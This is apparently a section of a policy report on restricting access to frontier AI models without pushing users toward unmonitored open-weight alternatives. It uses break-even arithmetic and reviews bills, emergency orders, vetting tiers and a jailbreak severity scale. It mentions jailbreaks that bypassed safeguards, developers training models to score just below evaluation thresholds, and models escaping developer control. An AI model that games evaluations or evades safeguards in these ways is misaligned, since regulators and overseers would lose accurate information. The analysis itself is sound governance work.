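If users leave a powerful hosted model for a weaker open one, an authority may lose oversight while the danger falls. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives some idea of the difference in hacking ability. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, the most capable American models completed 28.5 steps on average, Kimi K3 completed 17 and GLM-5.2 completed 11. In another test, the models tried to exploit 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The best American models gained the most serious kind of control in about 20 cases, and Kimi K3 in none.

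However, the testers had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability. The public versions have these safeguards on, whereas Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. A criminal cares about what a model will help with, so the practical gap between the public products may be much smaller than the gap in test scores.

When sudden rules drive ordinary customers from hosted to open-weight models, the harm to safety is indirect. An accounting firm that moves from Fable 5 to Kimi K3 becomes harder to monitor, but it was never going to attack anyone, and a criminal could download Kimi K3 whether or not the firm had moved. However, customers who move bring open-weight developers money and feedback, and a government has less to gain from a future safety rule on hosted models if fewer people use them.

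The capability gap between open-weight and closed models also keeps narrowing. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well at hacking as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the lag was six to ten months. Defenders with access to the best closed models can use this lag to find and fix flaws before everyone has access to similar capabilities.

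Assuming the lag will stay the same is risky. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had ever recorded. With a lag of four to seven months, open models would have caught up with them between August and November. Kimi K3, released in July, was still well behind the best American models, and UK AISI cautions that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will match those jumps.

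All of these comparisons concern deliberate misuse. Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that publishing a model's weights makes it more likely to escape human control. If that is right, the main reason to treat open models more strictly is what people might do with them, and that reason becomes stronger as the models improve. A government can tighten the rules on a hosted model when new dangers appear, but it has to judge an open one by the worst use anyone might find for it after release.

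## How could an AI safety regime restrict access without driving users away?

A safety rule can be worth having even if it pushes some users towards a model that nobody monitors. The rule reduces the danger from users who stay but increases the danger from those who leave, and a simple calculation gives the number who can leave before it does more harm than good.

### A break-even test

Suppose the expected harm from each user of a hosted AI model is 10 without any rule. A new access rule cuts this to 6 for users who stay, but it rises to 15 for users who switch to an unmonitored substitute. The rule therefore prevents 4 units of harm for each user who stays and adds 5 for each one who leaves. If a share *s* of users switch, total harm falls when 4(1 − *s*) is greater than 5*s*, or when *s* is below about 44 per cent.

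The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a rule can drive away many users and still help. Programmers who moved from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 in June wouldn't count as switchers, because Anthropic could still monitor them.

The answer depends heavily on the substitute. If it is weak enough that people who switch cause a harm of only 8, the rule reduces harm even if everyone leaves. If it is nearly as capable as the original and has no safeguards, so that the harm from people who switch rises to 30, the rule increases overall harm once 17 per cent have switched.

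The rule's effect also depends on which users leave. Suppose 10 of every 100 users are dangerous and cause 82 units of harm each, while the other 90 cause 2 units each. The average is still 10. As before, the rule cuts harm by 40 per cent for those who stay, and switching raises it by 50 per cent for those who leave.

| Who switches | Total harm from 100 users |
|---|---|
| No rule, so nobody | 1,000 |
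| Nobody, despite the rule | 600 |
| 5 dangerous users | 969 |
| 6 dangerous users | 1,043 |
| All 90 ordinary users | 762 |

The 44 per cent limit applies to the share of harm that moves, so the number of lost customers is by itself a poor measure of safety. The rule succeeds even if 90 harmless people leave, but fails if six dangerous ones do.

Strict rules and volatile rules probably drive away different users. A filter that blocks hacking gives hackers the most reason to leave. A model that becomes unavailable for 18 days is worse for a bank with deadlines than for a criminal who can wait. If that's right, the users who leave because of volatility will do less direct harm with the alternatives, though they will still give money and feedback to developers outside the authority's reach.

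### Published criteria and a statutory process

Users can plan around a restriction if they know what would trigger it. Hoefer (2026) points out in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that the US government already tests leading models through CAISI, but that no published standard links a test result to a restriction. Without one, each enforcement decision sets a precedent, and together these precedents can become a policy that nobody has debated.

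Hoefer describes two standards the government could adopt. Under an incremental-risk standard, officials would restrict a model only if it let an adversary do something that existing tools don't. Under a capability standard, they would restrict any model with a dangerous ability, even if other models had it. The incremental standard would keep restrictions rare, and Anthropic's defence in June relied on that reasoning, but to apply it officials would need to know what every other model can do. The capability standard is easier to apply, and Hoefer thinks critics dismiss it too quickly. A government that waits for proof that an ability is new may act too late, because nobody can take back an ability once it has spread.

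The incremental standard is also harder for customers to predict than it looks, because their continued access to a model would depend partly on what other companies had released.

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three bills that would create a statutory process. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated and let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would require approval before each release. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, the only one with sponsors from both parties, would put government evaluators inside the companies and require models to meet standards the government sets. Its sponsors released an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy,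 Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that an earlier Senate draft would also have overridden state AI laws. A single national rulebook is easier to follow than fifty. But in a letter to Senate leaders published by ARI (2026), which campaigns for AI regulation, a coalition objected that Congress could replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones.

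Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes Anthropic's own draft bill, which has much narrower triggers. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators, possibly paid by the AI companies, would have 72 hours to report such a risk.

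This rule would be very predictable for customers because the government could hardly ever use it. The June order would almost certainly have failed the test, since officials had one report of a narrow jailbreak and no time to show that a disaster was imminent. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) says the draft would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. After safety advocates objected, Anthropic said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

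Companies can also design products to barely meet published criteria. After the United States published its chip limits in 2022, Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 to fall just inside them. An AI developer could train a model to score just below a threshold on a known test. Regulators can publish the threshold and keep the test questions secret, but then a developer can't be sure in advance that its model will pass.

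### Notice and staged restriction

Advance notice of a restriction gives users time to set up a replacement, which removes much of the damage in the earlier worked example. But the danger that prompted the restriction continues during the notice period.

Suppose a sudden rule drives away 40 per cent of users, and the same rule with notice drives away 20 per cent. With the original numbers, harm per user after the rule takes effect is 9.6 in the first case and 7.8 in the second, but harm stays at 10 during the notice period. Over a year, giving notice does less harm as long as the notice is shorter than about ten months. If somebody discovers a flaw that raises harm to 50 until the rule takes effect, that limit falls to about two weeks. If the flaw raises harm to 500, the limit is little more than a day.

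Long notice therefore suits slow-moving risks, such as models gradually getting better at biology, but is a bad idea for a newly discovered flaw in a model's safeguards. The calculation assumes that notice halves the number of people who leave, which no study has measured. Notice doesn't stop people from looking for substitutes. Chinese firms had eleven months' warning of the 2007 American rule and still spent much more on research afterwards.

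Users may also rush to get what they can before a restriction begins, as Chinese companies did with Nvidia's chips. With a hosted model, a rival could use the notice period to train its own model on the hosted model's outputs (distillation).

An authority can reduce the risk of driving users away by tightening access in stages. It could first stop new customers from signing up and limit how much existing ones can use, then block the dangerous functions, and close the whole model only if those steps failed. At each stage, customers would be warned about the next. But staging only works if the danger grows slowly enough for officials to see whether the milder step was sufficient.

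### Europe's timetable and Washington's letters

The European Union's AI Act gives companies far more notice than the Commerce Department gave Anthropic. It became law in 2024 and takes effect in stages. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) lists the main dates. Bans on systems that manipulate people took effect in February 2025, and documentation duties for new general-purpose models followed in August 2025. Developers of the most capable models must also assess risks, test their models against attack and report incidents. Regulators could enforce those duties from 2 August 2026.

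Even this timetable has moved. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The change relaxed the rules, so it took no product away from anyone, but companies that had prepared early had spent money sooner than necessary. More companies may therefore wait the next time the EU sets a deadline.

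"Is informed" letters give companies much less to plan with. Just Security notes that the Commerce Department doesn't publish them and that they often come before broader public restrictions. A company that uses a rival supplier's model can't read the letter to find out whether its own supplier might be next. Just Security suggests that the Department could at least explain what the threat was, what would remove it and whether other models are likely to have the same weakness. Such an explanation would take little work and could follow an emergency order within days.

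The White House has also kept its newer process private. According to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), it announced its framework for evaluating frontier models in August but decided not to publish it. There is good reason to hide the details of hacking tests, since attackers could learn from them, but much less reason to hide who makes the decision or how a company can challenge it.

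The comparison makes Europe look slightly better than it should. The AI Act mostly regulates how developers test and document their models, and seldom decides who may use them, so Europe has never had to do what the June order did. Under Article 93, the Act's own emergency power, the Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine one that refuses. Users in Europe could therefore also lose a model at short notice, although the law that allows this is public.

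### Limits on dangerous functions

A government worried about hacking can restrict a model's help with hacking and leave its other uses alone. Anthropic, for example, sorts cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 into four categories. It tries to block everything in the worst category, which includes writing ransomware and sabotaging power or water systems. It also blocks high-risk work that security professionals do legitimately, such as developing exploits. It allows many lower-risk requests and tries not to interfere with ordinary debugging and repairs. Blocked requests go to the weaker Opus 4.8, so the user still gets a reply.

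Most customers would hardly notice if an AI company tightened its filter on requests for ransomware, because they have no use for it. An accountant could keep using the model as before, and so could a hospital that uses it to summarise records.

Narrow limits burden security workers most. Anthropic blocks some requests that are probably harmless, to reduce the chance that a harmful one gets through, and it made this safety margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Narrow limits can therefore drive users away too, as when Hugging Face turned to a Chinese model after an attack, and those who leave may be the defenders whom the authorities most want to help.

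These limits also depend on a filter that works, and in June Anthropic needed about two weeks to build and test a better one. A cruder filter that blocked everything related to security might have been enough in the meantime, but officials would have had to trust it to stop a technique that had just bypassed the existing safeguards.

### Access for vetted users and allies

A regime could also decide in advance who can keep using a dangerous model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposes three tiers. Anyone could use basic systems for learning, even anonymously. Researchers and businesses would register to use stronger systems, with tighter checks for more capable ones. Only vetted organisations could use the most powerful systems, and the host would log their use.

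The proposal would rate a system on its ability, autonomy, field of use and intended purpose, and place it in the highest tier that any of these indicates. A developer therefore couldn't get a powerful model into the lowest tier by calling it educational. The proposal treats the computing power used in training only as a rough minimum guide, because developers keep finding ways to build equally capable models with less. An independent body would assign the tiers, since developers can't credibly check themselves and legislators tend to be slow.

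Vetting customers in advance could make a sudden restriction much less disruptive. If Anthropic had already known which customers were safe to serve, the government could have left hospitals and banks connected and cut off everybody else. The letter of 26 June did something like this for Mythos 5, but two weeks late. A vetted company would also have less reason to fear the next order, and so to leave.

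However, some people will choose an open-weight model to avoid the burden of registration. Small firms and independent researchers are likely to find vetting hardest. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, warns that rules about use turn AI companies into gatekeepers that have to watch customers and judge their intentions, although the companies' commercial interests may not match the public's.

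Access could also be tiered by country. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) predicts that the United States will give close allies better models than other countries, much as it does with weapons. But the supplier of a hosted model can weaken or withdraw it at any time, whereas a fighter aircraft stays largely the same after delivery. The article therefore proposes that Washington agree with its allies on what determines their level of access, when it can restrict that access and what protects them from losing it abruptly. In return, allies would adopt common security standards, report incidents and prevent the technology from being passed on.

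Such an agreement would be most valuable to the governments that reacted worst in June. But they might not trust it, since a future president could ignore it in an emergency. A country placed in a lower tier might also decide to build its own model, even if it never lost access.

### Joint rules with other countries

If several countries adopt the same rule, users who leave one supplier are more likely to end up with another that follows it, so joint rules help even if they don't persuade any more users to stay. Suppose half of those who switch choose a foreign model under equivalent safeguards and therefore cause harm of 6 instead of 15. The break-even share in the original example then doubles, from 44 to 89 per cent.

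American controls on chipmaking equipment had a gap until the Dutch government restricted ASML's exports too. Anthropic hopes its work with the US government will become a template for international coordination, and MAIAM suggests a global standards body like the one that publishes the internet's technical protocols.

Chinese developers make most of the leading open-weight models, so a pact between the United States, Europe and Japan would cover the main hosted alternatives but not the substitutes that worry American officials most. It could still bind members' cloud companies when they host Chinese models. Negotiation is also slow, and a government that must consult ten others can't act the same evening. If any member could trigger a joint suspension, customers would have to worry about losing access whenever the most cautious government became alarmed.

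### A shared scale of safeguard failures

Anthropic and the government disagreed in June about how serious the jailbreak was, and they had no common way to measure it. Anthropic has since drafted a five-level scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Jailbreaks are rated on how much they let an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easy they are to turn into a real attack, and how easy they are to find. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

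A jailbreak that adds nothing to what existing tools can do gets the lowest rating, however good it is in other respects. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw before anyone else knew about it would score highly, but the same result today would score zero because every scanner already detects the flaw.

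The June jailbreak would also have scored zero, according to Anthropic's account of its own tests. But someone had to repeat the task on many other models to establish that, and officials didn't have those results on the first evening. Independent testers need to be ready to apply the scale if it is to settle arguments quickly.

*New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that in November the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, proposed a system for rating jailbreaks, similar to the one security teams use for ordinary software flaws. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to launch a standards body without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

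Companies have an interest in low scores. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave reports that developers listen to the findings of FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many of them, but dispute how severe the problems are, decide for themselves how long a fix should take and don't guarantee that they will act. Anthropic's draft lets a company use its judgment to raise a score but not to lower it. This is only a partial safeguard, because the company still calculates the original score.

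*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that government agencies set the levels instead, as they do for nuclear hazards and dangerous germs, and publish them within six months along with the safeguards each level requires. Federal examiners inside the companies would check compliance. Customers and foreign governments would probably trust the government's levels more than a company's own, but a company could revise its levels much faster when a new kind of attack appeared.

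### Emergency powers that expire

All of these designs make access more predictable, most of them by limiting what officials can decide on the spot. Those limits are dangerous when the threat is new. A criminal can use a jailbreak within hours, while a regulator needs months to write a rule. Officials may also be acting on intelligence they can't publish, and a threshold written last year won't cover an ability nobody had foreseen.

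One possible compromise is to let officials suspend an AI model immediately, but under an order that expires. Similarly, a US federal court can issue a temporary restraining order without first hearing the other side, but the order normally lasts no more than 14 days, and the judge can extend it only for good reason or if the other side agrees. Officials could suspend a model for 14 days and give the company written reasons the same day. Independent testers would then examine the danger, and any extension would need a public explanation and a court's approval.

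Under such a law, the June order would have expired on 26 June, only four days before the government withdrew it. The main benefit is that customers would have known the expiry date on the first evening, so somebody facing a two-month migration could reasonably have decided to wait.

Expiry could also tempt officials to suspend models more often, because each suspension would seem less drastic. In the earlier worked example, an unprotected user leaves once the yearly risk of losing the service exceeds 8 per cent. If a fixed end date halved the damage from each disruption, that threshold would rise to about 11 per cent. But if officials then suspended models one and a half times as often, the risk would rise from 8 to 12 per cent and the user would still leave.

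Temporary measures also tend to outlast their original terms. Presidents have renewed the national emergency over Iran every year since 1979, and the Commerce Department renewed its 90-day licence for Huawei's existing phones five times, so it lasted well over a year. Repeated extensions can make planning harder than a permanent ban does, so a useful law would allow perhaps one extension. If the danger remained after that, the law would require an ordinary rule with public comment, which the government would have had a month to write.

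Officials would also need to prepare for emergencies. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* asks what evidence should trigger a shutdown, who may order it and whether anyone has tested the procedure. With a drill before June, officials would have learned that Anthropic couldn't separate its users by nationality, and they could have written a narrower order.

Hashim, Irwin and Ford note that under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the bill's other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Until then, the government would have a clear legal power to stop models but lack most of the standards that would make its decisions predictable.

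Expiring orders can therefore let regulators act quickly and limit the uncertainty, but customers still won't know when the next order will come. Such orders also work only on hosted models.

### Is a delay worth having?

Some critics think better design won't help because model controls can't work. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that American chip controls failed to preserve a lead over China and may have helped erode it, and that controls on models will lead foreign customers to look elsewhere. James Lewis, writing for CEPA, calls the June ban irrelevant. He writes that at least four other countries have hacking abilities close to America's, and that China has announced programs that find software flaws about as well as Mythos does. He would rather make software safer in the first place.

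Part of this evidence is weak. The gap with China narrowed while the chip controls were in force, but it might have narrowed faster without them. Graylin and Rosenwasser also present Zhipu's release of GLM-5.2 as a response to the order. Such a model takes months to develop, so the order could have affected the advertising and perhaps the release date, but not the decision to build it.

They support regulating confidently at home but object to denying access abroad, so they could accept much of what the bills in Congress propose. They point out that China requires a security assessment and registration before a company offers a model to the public, and that more than 700 models had completed the process by the end of 2025.

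Supporters of controls don't usually claim that controls can stop all misuse. Reddie thinks safeguards should make harmful activity harder while keeping the technology useful. Restricting a closed model might give defenders about four to seven months, which is how far leading open-weight models have recently lagged behind closed ones at hacking. But if an order also locks out defenders, as the June order did, they lose much of the benefit of that delay.

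The break-even test shows when such a delay reduces harm overall. Suppose a rule drives 60 per cent of users to a substitute that is weak for the first six months, so each user who switches does 8 units of harm a month. Average monthly harm per user falls from 10 to 7.2. Then the substitute catches up, the harm from each switcher rises to 15, and the average becomes 11.4. The rule prevents 2.8 units of harm per user in each early month and adds 1.4 in each later one, so after 18 months the added harm equals the harm prevented. Officials should therefore review a restriction whenever a comparable open-weight model appears. Lifting it wouldn't bring back all the users who had gone to the trouble of switching, but it would stop the rule from driving away more.
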